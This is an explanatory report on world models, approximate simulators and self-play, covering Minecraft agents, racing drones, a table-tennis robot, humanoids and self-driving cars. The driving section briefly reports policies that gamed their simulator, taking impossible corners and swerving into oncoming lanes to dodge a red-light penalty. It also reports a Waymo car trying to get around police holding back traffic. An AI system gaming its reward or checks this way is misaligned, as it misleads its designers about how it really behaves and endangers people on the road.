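More than half of the improvement in making iron pickaxes came from learning to predict video, which raised the success rate from 0.6% to 16.9% before the agent had practised anything. Imagination training, in which the agent practised inside its learned model, then raised the rate to 29.0%. This practice helped most with the later items, where imitation was weakest, and cut the average time to make an iron pickaxe from 17.0 minutes to 13.3.

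The diamond figure comes from seven successes in 1,000 episodes, enough to make it unlikely that the difference from the imitating agents was luck, but too few to measure the success rate precisely. In those seven episodes, the agent took 20.7 minutes on average, about as long as an experienced person. Because it failed in the other 993, it is far from superhuman at this task.

The agent also had help with planning. With a discount factor of γ = 0.997, a reward 50 seconds away counts for about 5% of its full value, and a diamond 20 minutes away counts for almost nothing. Hafner and colleagues therefore gave Dreamer 4 a fixed list of 25 subtasks to follow in order during the test, starting with ten logs and ending with the diamond. The agent had learned how to carry out each subtask.

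### How accurate the Minecraft model was

Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside the world model with a mouse and keyboard. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, which included digging a pit, building a wall and riding a boat. The player completed five in a large version of Oasis, the best earlier model in the comparison. When the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, the model tended to fill in a large structure the player had not built.

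Hafner and colleagues call Dreamer 4's model "far from a full clone of the game". It could take in only the last 9.6 seconds of play, while a typical human run to a diamond lasts about 125 times as long. If the player turned away from a wall for longer than 9.6 seconds, the model had no record of what the wall looked like. Inventory items were sometimes unclear or changed over time. The agent still improved by practising in the model, probably because many of the skills it needed, such as chopping a tree, take only a few seconds at a time.

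They also tested how much of the data had to include the players' actions, by training versions of the model on all the video but giving them the actions for only part of it. With 100 hours of actions, the model gained 85% as much pixel accuracy as with all 2,541 hours, and did equally well on a measure of image structure. Each prediction covered only 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds.

In another test, the model was trained on video of all three Minecraft dimensions, with actions recorded only for the ordinary world. In the other two dimensions, which look very different, it achieved about three quarters of the possible gain in pixel accuracy. An earlier model trained only on the ordinary world predicted those dimensions poorly, so the video of them was necessary. This matters outside games because ordinary video is plentiful, while recordings of what a robot's motors did are scarce.

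### Successors in 2026

Newer work has mostly tried to make world models more accurate over long rollouts or to reduce the experience they need. *Embodied Graph* (2026) compared Dreamer 3 and three other methods in Minecraft with a model that represents relations between things in the game. Only this model found diamonds within 5 million training steps, a twentieth of the number Dreamer 3 was originally given. Like Dreamer 3, it learned by playing. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) applies an approach like Dreamer 4's to the Atari game Boxing. A policy first imitates recorded play and then practises in a model trained on recordings.

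*Physical AI* points out that a policy that learns from fixed recordings is still limited by what they cover. One robot system described in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) therefore feeds the updated policy's rollouts back into the model. Hafner and colleagues also suggest adding small amounts of corrective data from the real environment to Dreamer 4.

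### Taking away access to the rules

The four agents had progressively less access to the true rules:

| Agent | Source of next states in search or imagined practice | Experience under the true rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Rules program | Its own games | Superhuman at Go, chess and shogi |
| MuZero | Learned model | Its own games | Same level as AlphaZero |
| Dreamer 3 | Learned model | About 1,400 hours of its own play | Diamond in 0.4% of episodes |
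| Dreamer 4 | Learned model | 2,541 hours of human play | Diamond in 0.7% of episodes |

The first two rows are close to a controlled experiment because the games and most of the method stayed the same. They show that superhuman lookahead doesn't need a perfect simulator, at least in games without hidden information or chance.

The large drop in performance from MuZero to Dreamer 3 is harder to interpret. Both agents learned by playing the real game, so lost access to it can't be the main reason. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 3 outperformed MuZero on Atari when both had 200 million frames, so it isn't simply a weaker method either. Performance probably fell because Minecraft is much harder, with its long chain of steps and hidden surroundings.

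The last two rows don't show that recordings are better than practice, because Dreamer 4 had human examples, a list of subtasks and twice as long per episode, although it had to use an ordinary mouse and keyboard. A cleaner test would be to train an agent like Dreamer 4 only on recorded human games of Go and check whether it could beat the people who played them. None of these studies did that, so they don't show whether an agent can become superhuman without practicing under the true rules itself.

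MuZero's result may be more relevant to robots. Apart from the list of legal moves, MuZero needed only online access to the game, because it returned to earlier positions only inside its own model. A robot arm has the same kind of access to the real world, so its main difficulty is getting enough practice. MuZero could play each Atari game for the equivalent of more than ten years by running many copies at once, which a single arm can't do.

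## Robots that beat human athletes after training in approximate simulators

Roboticists can give a robot arm years of practice in a physics simulator. To deal with the simulator's errors, they adjust it to match measurements of the real machine, vary its settings during training, and use real data to learn corrections to its equations. Robots trained this way have beaten champion drone pilots and professional table tennis players.

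### Ways to carry a policy into the real world

*System identification* means choosing a simulator's parameters so that its predictions match recordings of the real machine. If x is the recorded state, a the action and f the simulator with parameters θ, the engineer looks for the θ that minimises

Σₜ ‖xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ, aₜ; θ)‖²

Acosta and colleagues tuned three physics engines to match recorded tosses of a cube. The errors that remained show the limit of tuning, since adjusting friction or stiffness cannot correct an equation that is only approximately right.

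*Domain randomisation* accepts that the simulator is wrong and makes it wrong in many different ways. Each training episode draws new parameters ξ from a chosen range, and training looks for the policy with the highest average reward over all of them:

maximise E[J(π, ξ)]

where J is the expected total reward of policy π in a simulator with parameters ξ. If the range is wide enough, the real machine behaves like one more variation.

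Suppose the robot arm has to lift a 300-gram cup while squeezing it as gently as possible. Two fingers can hold the cup if each presses with a force of at least mg/2μ, where mg is the cup's weight (2.9 newtons) and μ is the friction coefficient. In a simulator with μ fixed at 0.5, the arm learns to press with about 2.9 newtons. If the real value is 0.4, it needs 3.7 newtons and drops the cup. An arm trained with μ randomised between 0.3 and 0.7 learns to press with 4.9 newtons, which holds the cup at any friction in that range but is more force than most cups require. Measuring the friction to within 0.05 would allow training on a narrower range, which would produce a gentler grip.

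A *learned correction* deals with errors in the equations themselves. Engineers record what the real machine does, subtract what the simulator predicted, and train a model g on the differences. The corrected simulator is then

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ) + g(xₜ, aₜ)

The correction can include effects that nobody wrote an equation for, but it is reliable only near the states and actions in the recordings.

### Dactyl and Swift

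OpenAI's Dactyl project was an early test of the limits of randomisation. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) trained a policy to turn a block to a target orientation in the palm of a five-fingered robot hand. Physics engines simulate this kind of task poorly because it involves many small, sliding contacts. OpenAI varied the friction, the masses, the size of the block, the strength of the motors and the sensor noise, and gave the policy about 100 years of simulated practice in roughly two days. The network had a memory, so it could use the block's earlier movements to adapt to the current conditions.

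The real hand reached a median of 13 target orientations in a row before it failed, in trials that stopped at 50. A policy trained without randomisation had a median of zero. In 2019, OpenAI used the same approach to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube with one robot hand, but widened the randomisation ranges automatically as the policy improved. The policy trained for the equivalent of about 13,000 years in simulation, and the hand finished only 20% of its attempts at the hardest scrambles. Dactyl showed that a policy could transfer from a crude simulation of contact, but people are much better at both tasks.

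Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich and Intel, was the first of these systems to compete with champions. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes races on an indoor course of seven square gates, 75 metres per lap. Human racers wear a headset that shows the view from a camera on their drone. Swift used its own camera and motion sensors, and did all its computation on board.

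Kaufmann and colleagues first trained a policy in a detailed simulator of the drone's flight. They then flew it on the real course while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's position, which revealed two sources of error. The errors in Swift's estimates of its own position looked random, so the researchers modelled them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can generate realistic random errors. The errors in the simulated forces were mostly repeatable, so it was enough to average the corrections needed in the most similar recorded states. The researchers added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy further. Swift raced without help from the motion-capture system.

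Three champions practised on the course for a week and then raced Swift. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower.

The comparison was nearly fair, with advantages on each side. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, against an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it could sense its own acceleration. The humans' cameras refreshed four times as fast. The pilots could also carry on after a crash, which Swift had never trained to do, and cope with a change in lighting. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the errors they corrected depend on the particular drone, sensors, track and surroundings. A new course could therefore require new recordings.

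### Drone racing without outside measurements

In April 2025, a contest in Abu Dhabi removed the conditions that Swift had relied on. The organisers built the drones, designed the course, provided no motion-capture system and barred teams from measuring the track precisely. Each drone had a single forward-facing camera, a cheap type that distorts images during fast movement. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe in *MonoRace* how their team from Delft University of Technology won.

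Their simulator described the drone with 30 numbers, and they randomised almost all of them heavily. For one controller, M17, most parameters varied by 40% either way. The top motor speed, nominally 3,100 radians per second, ranged from about 2,080 to 4,120 across the practice drones. The motors' time constant, nominally 25 milliseconds, ranged from 12.5 to 37.5. A network with three layers of only 64 neurons learned to fly all these drones, sending commands straight to the motors 500 times a second.

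On the team's fastest lap, the forces on the real drone differed considerably from the nominal model, mostly by up to 30%, but the drone remained stable even when the difference was larger. The team gave up some speed for safety. Its most reliable controller, M23, trained with variations of around 50%, completed 88.4% of 43 flights and took about 23 seconds for two laps. The fastest controller, M16, trained with a narrower range for several parameters and took 16.56 seconds. M16 also had a different reward, so the range of variation doesn't account for the whole difference.

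Bahnam and colleagues instead used system identification for the camera, measuring its angle from images of the racing gates. The camera's flexible mount shifted after every crash or repair, and a small error in the assumed angle made the drone misjudge its position. After a repair, they flew the drone around the course with one of the safer controllers. A program then adjusted the assumed angle until the predicted outlines of the gates matched those in the recorded images.

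The simulator was also useful for scoring controllers on speed, since average lap times in simulation closely matched the real ones. Simulated crash rates were less reliable because the simulator didn't accurately reproduce the errors in visual position estimates that caused some of the real crashes.

In the knockout against humans, the Delft drone beat three world champions in succession. The fastest human time was 19.14 seconds. The drone's margin over that time probably exaggerates the difference in ability, since a pilot whose opponent has crashed has no reason to hurry. Neither drone recorded a finishing time in the final, so the result was less decisive than the title suggests. Two of the other AI teams failed to finish their quarter-finals and lost to humans. In a separate race among four AI drones, the Delft entry came third because it had no way to avoid collisions.

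*On Your Own* (2025) describes another racing drone. It outperformed professional pilots in an arena fitted with measuring equipment and was competitive with a champion without that equipment. Autonomous drones can now beat the best pilots around a known indoor course, but their performance still depends on what the builders can measure and on how crowded the course is.

### How Ace sees and trains

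Sony's table tennis robot Ace is a better test than Swift of whether an approximate simulator can prepare a policy to face a human opponent. The drone Swift won by flying fast and ignoring its opponent, but Ace has to return whatever its opponent hits, often with spin that bends the ball's flight and changes its bounce. Peter Dürr and colleagues described Ace in *Nature* in April 2026, after about five years of work.

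Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* lists nine ordinary cameras around Ace's court, which together locate the ball 200 times a second, and three event cameras, which register only changes in brightness. Moving mirrors keep the event cameras pointed at the ball so they can measure its spin. The system has an estimate of the ball's state within 10.2 milliseconds. The arm has two sliding joints and six rotating ones, and its policy can adjust a swing 1,000 times a second. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), the whole delay from sensing to acting is 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. A large part of Ace's advantage therefore comes from its sensors and reactions.

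Sony trained the robot's policy for rallies by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Physics models, each combining equations with learned corrections, computed the ball's flight, its bounce off the table and its contact with the racket. The practice shots started from recordings of people playing, so Sony needed only a realistic range of incoming balls and didn't have to simulate a human opponent's body or decisions.

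Training also used the exact state of the simulated ball, which only a simulator can provide. A second network, the critic, received this state and estimated how much reward the policy would earn, and training used these estimates to improve the policy. The policy itself received only noisy readings like those from real cameras. After training, Ace no longer needed the critic. Dürr hadn't expected the method to work on a physical robot, but the policy learned to combine its sensor readings and anticipate the ball's path. A simulator can provide the exact state of its simulated ball no matter how badly its equations match the real one.

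The team ran the trained policy on the real robot without any further learning. Serves came instead from a search program that looked for fast, heavily spinning ones in simulation. The team tried these on the robot and discarded those that failed. At first, every simulated serve used the same toss. For the 2026 matches, the search also applied domain randomisation to serves by varying the toss, the part that is hardest to repeat exactly, and far fewer serves failed on the robot.

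### Ace's matches

In April 2025, Ace played two professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, and five elite players, who had trained for an average of 20 hours a week and had more than ten years of experience. Nature Asia's *ロボット工学:卓球ロボットが鮮やかなプレーを披露* (2026) reports that Ace won three of its five matches against the elite players and lost both matches against the professionals, taking one game from them. Sony AI (2026) adds that Ace scored 16 points directly from serves against the elite players, who scored eight that way against Ace. Ace returned more than 75% of balls at spins up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 turns a second, while the heaviest spins in table tennis exceed 160 turns a second.

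Ace beat a professional for the first time in December 2025. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results of matches against eight more between February and April 2026. Ace beat seven of them at least once:

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
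| Shiomi, first session | 32 (women) | 75% | No |
| Shiomi, second session | 32 (women) | 100% | No |
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |

Some of these rankings were years old, but Miyuu Kihara was 26th in the world when she lost and Miu Hirano was 31st. The matches were best of three games, which leaves more to chance than a longer format.

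Ace did better against the women than against the men, and the only opponent it never beat was the lowest ranked. Hirano, who has won two Olympic silver medals, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because men with stronger serves or more power could break through its defence. Her explanation is plausible and fits Sony's measurements. By 2026, Ace hit the ball about as fast as the professionals did, but it couldn't produce their most extreme spin.

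Ace is therefore a professional-level player, not yet a superhuman one. Its record may also overstate its ability, because every opponent was new to playing it. KataGo lost to a person who had studied its weaknesses, and no professional has had a similar chance to study Ace. Shiomi did worse in her second session than in her first, which is mild evidence that Ace has no weakness that is easy to exploit. Hirano found that she couldn't read the robot's intentions or unsettle it, but this might matter less to a player who had practised against it for months.

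### What real matches added to the simulator

In simulation, Ace could practise only against the kinds of shots Sony had recorded, and Sony had checked the simulated physics only at the speeds recorded so far. Both limits showed when Ace played stronger opponents. As the rallies got faster, Dürr's team found that the simulator overestimated air resistance on very fast shots. The simulated ball dropped sooner than a real one, so a smash that landed on the table in simulation could fly past the end in reality.

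The matches also supplied the data to fix this. Sony used this data to update the equations and learned corrections for the ball's flight, bounce and contact with the racket. It also added the professionals' shots to the range that Ace trained on. The improved simulator produced a stronger robot, which could keep up with better players and so collect data at higher speeds and spins. Better cameras also helped, because cleaner recordings revealed effects that noise had hidden.

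This is the same cycle as in MBPO. Ace needs comparatively little real play because the matches are used to correct the simulator, where the policy then practices its strokes. But the available opponents limit how much Ace can improve this way. Sony AI acknowledges that Ace has to face progressively stronger players to learn how they play, whereas AlphaZero's opponent improved automatically.

Faster shots also left Ace less time to react. Sony therefore added a reward for moving early to a good hitting position, so people were still redesigning the task as well as the physics. At the same time, the policy network roughly doubled in size, and a single network that could play nine types of shot replaced separate ones. The robot's base became more than four kilograms lighter, two motors became more powerful, and ball detection became about 1.5 milliseconds faster. Sony hasn't separated the effects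 of these changes, so the matches don't show how much of the improvement came from the better simulator.

Some mismatches remain. Dürr says extreme smashes still fly too far in reality. The policy also tends to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, even when stepping back would allow a better shot. Sony didn't intend this habit and expects better exploration in training to reduce it.

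### Humanoid records and whole-body control

Humanoid robots beat several human athletics records in 2026. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing on 22 August, Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 (Xinhua, *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing*, 2026). The best robot time fell to 8.86 seconds three days later, and Tiangong Ultra ran 8.64 in the final on 26 August (Global Times, *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s*, 2026). In April, a robot from the phone maker Honor had finished a half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds while navigating by itself, almost seven minutes faster than the human record.

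Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* reports that robots at the Games also beat the human records in the 400 metres, the 1,500 metres and the high jump. The robots competed under their own conditions and had bodies built for the event. Popa (2026) reports in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* that Honor lengthened its robot's legs by ten centimetres beforehand. Popa argues that running fast on a known course is much easier for a machine than folding laundry.

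The robot that ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell with sparks coming from its waist. In ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026), the roboticist Dennis Hong calls the speed a significant milestone, because balance and impacts become harder to manage as a robot runs faster. He considers it harder to stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes. The times show that humanoids can sprint faster than any human. They are weaker evidence about simulators, because the news reports don't explain how the makers trained the robots.

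*SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) trained one whole-body control policy to make a humanoid copy recorded human movements, including dances, rolls and flips. The policy practised in a world model that approximated the output of a physics engine, which itself only approximates real physics.

At the usual settings, the world model ran more than ten times faster than the engine it copied. Unlike the engine, it was also differentiable, so training could calculate how a small change in each motor command would change the later reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to estimate this by trying many random variations. With these gradients, the policy needed about 64 times fewer simulated steps than a standard method did in the same world model.

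The rollouts started from states recorded in the engine and lasted only 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds. A critic estimated the reward beyond that point. Policies trained without the critic copied movements about as well, but in simulation they kept stumbling after even a gentle push, probably because regaining balance takes longer than 0.64 seconds. As in MBPO, the current policy collected new data for the world model throughout training, here from the engine.

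After three hours of training on one GPU, the policy failed on 25 of 129,514 simulated test movements. SONIC, an earlier system that had trained for a week on 128 GPUs, failed on 179. The two runs used different GPUs and different amounts of data. In a more controlled comparison, Liao and colleagues used a standard method to train a policy directly in the engine on the same movements. After 18 hours on eight GPUs, that policy still hadn't reached the score SuperMimic reached on one GPU in 1.2 hours.

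Liao and colleagues then ran the policy on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, which performed a skipping jump, a side roll and two kinds of flip without separate tuning for each. They had randomised the friction, the robot's centre of mass and its calibration errors during training. They trained the world model without data from the real robot, so it could not correct the physics engine's errors. The transfer worked because the engine was already accurate enough for a rigid body on a flat floor.

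When SuperMimic's library of movements grew from one hour to 264, the world model's prediction error hardly changed, because every movement involved the same body and the same floor. One model could therefore serve thousands of movements. Adding objects would be different, since each has its own weight, shape and friction. Liao and colleagues trained only on flat ground, with no objects to handle.

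### Why sport suits an approximate simulator

A table tennis rally is over in seconds, a drone race in Abu Dhabi took less than half a minute, and the humanoid copied movements that gave it a new target at every step. Model errors have little time to build up in such short tasks. The robots also observe the real world while they act. If Ace's simulator was slightly wrong about how a ball curves, the cameras still show the ball's actual position a few milliseconds later, and the policy adjusts the swing.

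Sport also has a score, which most physical tasks lack. A drone either passes through a gate or misses it, and a ball either lands on the table or doesn't. Designers still have to add rewards for smooth movement or good positioning, but they can check the result against a score that people already accept.

The rules of a sport also standardise the objects that a simulator must model, whereas a kitchen has no such standards. Every official table tennis ball is 40 millimetres wide, and tables have fixed dimensions. Sony could spend years refining its models of one ball, one table and one racket. The Delft team knew the size and shape of every gate.

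Of these systems, MonoRace is the clearest counterexample to the claim that superhuman performance in the real world is logically impossible without a perfect simulator. It beat champions on a physical course after training in a simulator whose forces were often wrong by tens of percent. It is harder to generalise about the resources such results require. SuperMimic needed three hours on one GPU, but it started from a mature physics engine and a large library of recorded movements. Ace needed five years, custom hardware and a supply of professional opponents for a single sport.

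## Self-driving cars: self-play in simple simulators and the road record

A self-driving car can learn by self-play, as AlphaZero did, because the drivers around it have much the same task and copies of its own policy can take their places. A robot arm lifting a cup has no opponent, so it can't learn this way. Driving also requires a less detailed physical simulation. A simulator for the arm has to model how it touches the cup, but a driving simulator can record any collision as a failure without computing the damage.

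### A world of moving rectangles

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at a very large scale. Gigaflow, the simulator they built at Apple, produces no images and has very little physics. Cars, cyclists and pedestrians are rectangles on a flat map, and height matters only where one road crosses over another. Every 0.3 seconds, each agent picks one of 12 changes to its forward and sideways acceleration. The simulator then moves its rectangle along an arc of radius v²/a, where v is the speed and a is the sideways acceleration. For example, a car doing 10 metres per second with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² moves three metres along an arc of radius 50 metres and turns about 3.4 degrees.

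This simplicity makes the simulator fast. Eight GPUs ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 agents, and simulated driving about 360,000 times faster than real time. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. At the stated cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run would cost less than $8,000.

A single network controlled every moving agent. It trained on distorted versions of eight synthetic town maps, without any recordings of human driving. The nine-part reward favoured reaching destinations, making progress and keeping to lanes, and penalised collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, reversing, harsh manoeuvres and wasted time. Most of the reward weights varied randomly between agents, so some drove cautiously and others ran red lights. Each agent had access only to its own weights. Up to 5% of agents occasionally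 couldn't detect other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. The Delft drone team also used randomisation, varying its simulated motors.

Because the training discounted later rewards, an agent facing a long red light might do better by driving through it than by waiting. The designers therefore kept red lights to ten seconds or less in training, and found that the policy still waited at longer ones in the tests.

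### Scores on outside benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy without further training on three benchmarks that other groups had built:

| Benchmark | Test | Gigaflow | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Routes of a few minutes in synthetic towns, with staged hazards | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | Short scenes based on recorded driving in four cities | 93.8 | 92.2 |
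| Waymax | Eight-second scenes from Waymo's recordings | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The CARLA figures average three sets of routes, and the Gigaflow team devised the formula for the Waymax score. The policy collided in 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenes. The team watched all of these collisions and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

These are strong results for a policy that had trained only among simulated rectangles. But simple rule-following programs drove the other cars in all three benchmarks, even in the scenes taken from real recordings. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the policy would drive among people.

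The same is true of the paper's average of 3 million kilometres between incidents. In that Gigaflow test, every other driver was a copy of the same policy, set to drive cautiously. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, and a study in San Francisco found one crash per 24,800 kilometres. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, a paper from the same month, reported that the best driving agents trained by reinforcement learning still fell far short of these human rates.

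A group in Estonia tried to build a similar system and had much less success. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a map of Tartu, where they hope to use them in a real car. On one set of CARLA routes, their transformer policy scored 29 and Gigaflow's scored 93. This was not an exact replication, because their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and the transformer trained on only 57 years of driving.

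Their policies also exploited the simulator. Early versions took corners at speeds no real car could manage, until the team added a limit on friction. The simulator drew each traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised any car that crossed it on red. In later versions, some cars ran red lights without a penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane to get around the line.

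### Conventions that people don't share

AlphaZero didn't need to practise against people, because Go is purely competitive. Driving is partly cooperative. Suppose two cars meet on a road without markings, and each gets +1 if they pass safely and −1 if they crash:

| | Other car keeps left | Other car keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner keeps left** | +1 | −1 |
| **Learner keeps right** | −1 | +1 |

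Self-play can settle on driving on either side of the road, since both work when every driver is a copy of the same policy. If it settles on the left, the policy will avoid collisions in simulation but crash into oncoming human drivers who keep right. Neither more self-play nor a more accurate model of tyres and brakes will reveal the problem.

Sisask and colleagues found a convention like this in their own policy. They set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and another on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The side road had a give-way line. No cars collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road let the other go first. When the researchers hid the line from the cars, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The policy had learned its own rule for who goes first, which a human driver on either road would probably misread.

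The designer can add a reward for each missing convention, but some conventions are hard to define. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car gave way. Gigaflow's policy trained without human data, but its nine reward terms encode human knowledge, such as which side of the road to use and what a red light means.

### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, replaced most of this reward design with a small sample of real driving. They first trained a network, the anchor τ, to imitate the sample. Then they trained a policy π by self-play with a very simple reward: +1 for reaching the destination, and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Training minimised

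L(π) + λ · average of Σ τ(a|o) log [τ(a|o) / π(a|o)]

where L is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, o is what the car observes, the sum runs over its possible actions a, and λ sets the strength of the anchor. The average is over the situations that the policy gets into during self-play.

If the anchor keeps right 95% of the time and the policy does so only 5% of the time, the sum is 2.65. If the policy keeps right 80% of the time, the sum is only 0.09. The penalty therefore strongly discourages the policy from abandoning a common human choice but allows smaller departures from the anchor, for example to avoid a crash. Dreamer 4 used a similar penalty to stay close to human play in Minecraft.

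To test the policies, Cornelisse and colleagues put them into 10,000 recorded scenes that they hadn't trained on. The other road users repeated exactly what they had done in the recording. The table compares self-play with SMART, a leading method that imitates human driving:

| Method | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
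| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Anchoring the policies to half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. SMART's results with the same amount of data show that it is far too little to teach driving by imitation alone. The policies learned to avoid collisions from about 63 years of simulated driving, and they used the human sample mainly to learn which of many workable driving styles people use. Anchored policies kept a greater distance from other cars and took 64 time steps on average to finish a scene, compared with 38 without the anchor. The collisions they caused were also usually milder. The share of at-fault collisions involving a change in speed of more than 15 miles an hour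 was 2% with the anchor, compared with 23% without it.

With anchoring, however, the cars left the road about twice as often. In the 200 hardest scenes, at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. The test only roughly approximates driving among people, because recorded drivers can't react to the car. Even self-play without an anchor used some human data, because its starting positions and destinations came from Waymo's recordings. An earlier method, *SPACeR* (2025), used a much larger model of human driving as its anchor, so the newer result mainly shows how little data an anchor needs.

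### New cities and camera images

A policy that imitates drivers in one city can fail badly in another. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) moved a policy from Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the left, and it reached its destination in only 42% of simulated scenes. They then built a simulator from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and typical traffic density, and trained the policy there by self-play while keeping it close to its Boston version. Its success rate rose to over 90%, and it also drove more like people in Singapore.

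*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) used no human demonstrations. It trained a driving policy on real road maps from several cities, filled with randomly generated traffic that included crashed vehicles, jaywalkers and construction zones, which Gigaflow had left out. The policy learned to drive on the left where the map required it, and it came first on both the standard nuPlan test and a harder one made up of unusual situations. *SHRED* (2026) extends self-play by giving cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own rewards and ways of moving.

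All these policies receive the exact positions of nearby objects, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. Training directly on realistic images would be very slow, so Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, split the training into stages. They first trained a teacher policy by self-play with exact positions. A student policy then drove every car in a simulator that drew the world as plain coloured boxes seen from the driver's seat, and learned to predict the path the teacher would take from each situation. Finally, they retrained only the part of the student that processes images, using pairs of real photographs and matching box drawings, so that a photograph had the same effect inside the network as its matching drawing.

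The student scored 38.5 on HUGSIM, a benchmark that reconstructs real streets as realistic 3D scenes, while the same network trained to imitate people scored 35.7. On the most difficult scenes, however, the self-play version did worse, scoring 21.6 against 32.5. Rowe and colleagues found that it tended to yield to aggressive drivers and get stuck, while the imitator often escaped by driving fast. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also separates learning to drive from learning to see. Its policy drove 2.4 billion simulated kilometres before it learned to use camera images, and it matched or beat earlier camera-based methods on HUGSIM. *Pictura* (2026) generates simplified camera views fast enough to use during self-play.

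These scores all come from simulators or recordings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they worked entirely in simulation, and Cornelisse and colleagues call transfer to real roads an open question. Some companies do use self-play. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training autonomous trucks this way to prepare them for rare combinations of events, such as a driver drifting out of lane just as the car ahead brakes. However, a company's description of its training is weaker evidence than a measured crash rate.

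### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries passengers in cars with no driver. Its latest safety analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco area. The company calculates that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a difference of 841. That implies roughly 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. For crashes with serious injuries, the reduction was 95%, or about 3 instead of 58.

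Waymo's crash data comes from reports it must file with the federal road safety agency. The comparison counts every crash, regardless of fault, and compares the total with Waymo's estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. According to an earlier version of Waymo's safety page, the human figures cover surface streets but not freeways. Waymo's cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

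Waymo made this comparison itself, but an outside group, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, has also studied its crash record. The institute, a research body funded by insurers, analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers in the same places and years, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the exception, with a higher crash rate than for human drivers. Waymo opened its public service there only in 2025, so that rate is probably based on relatively few miles. The two studies measured different kinds of crash over different periods, but both found a large overall advantage for Waymo.

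Neither study shows that Waymo's cars are superhuman, because both compare them with average drivers instead of the best ones. The average human crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A sober, experienced driver does better than average, though probably not so much better as to cause 95% fewer serious injuries. Comparing the cars with the safest human drivers on the same streets would be more informative.

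### Construction zones and the freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Fortune reported that month that one car had also tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. Safety problems had already halted its freeway rides in California once that year. After the ban, Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars continued to drive on city streets.

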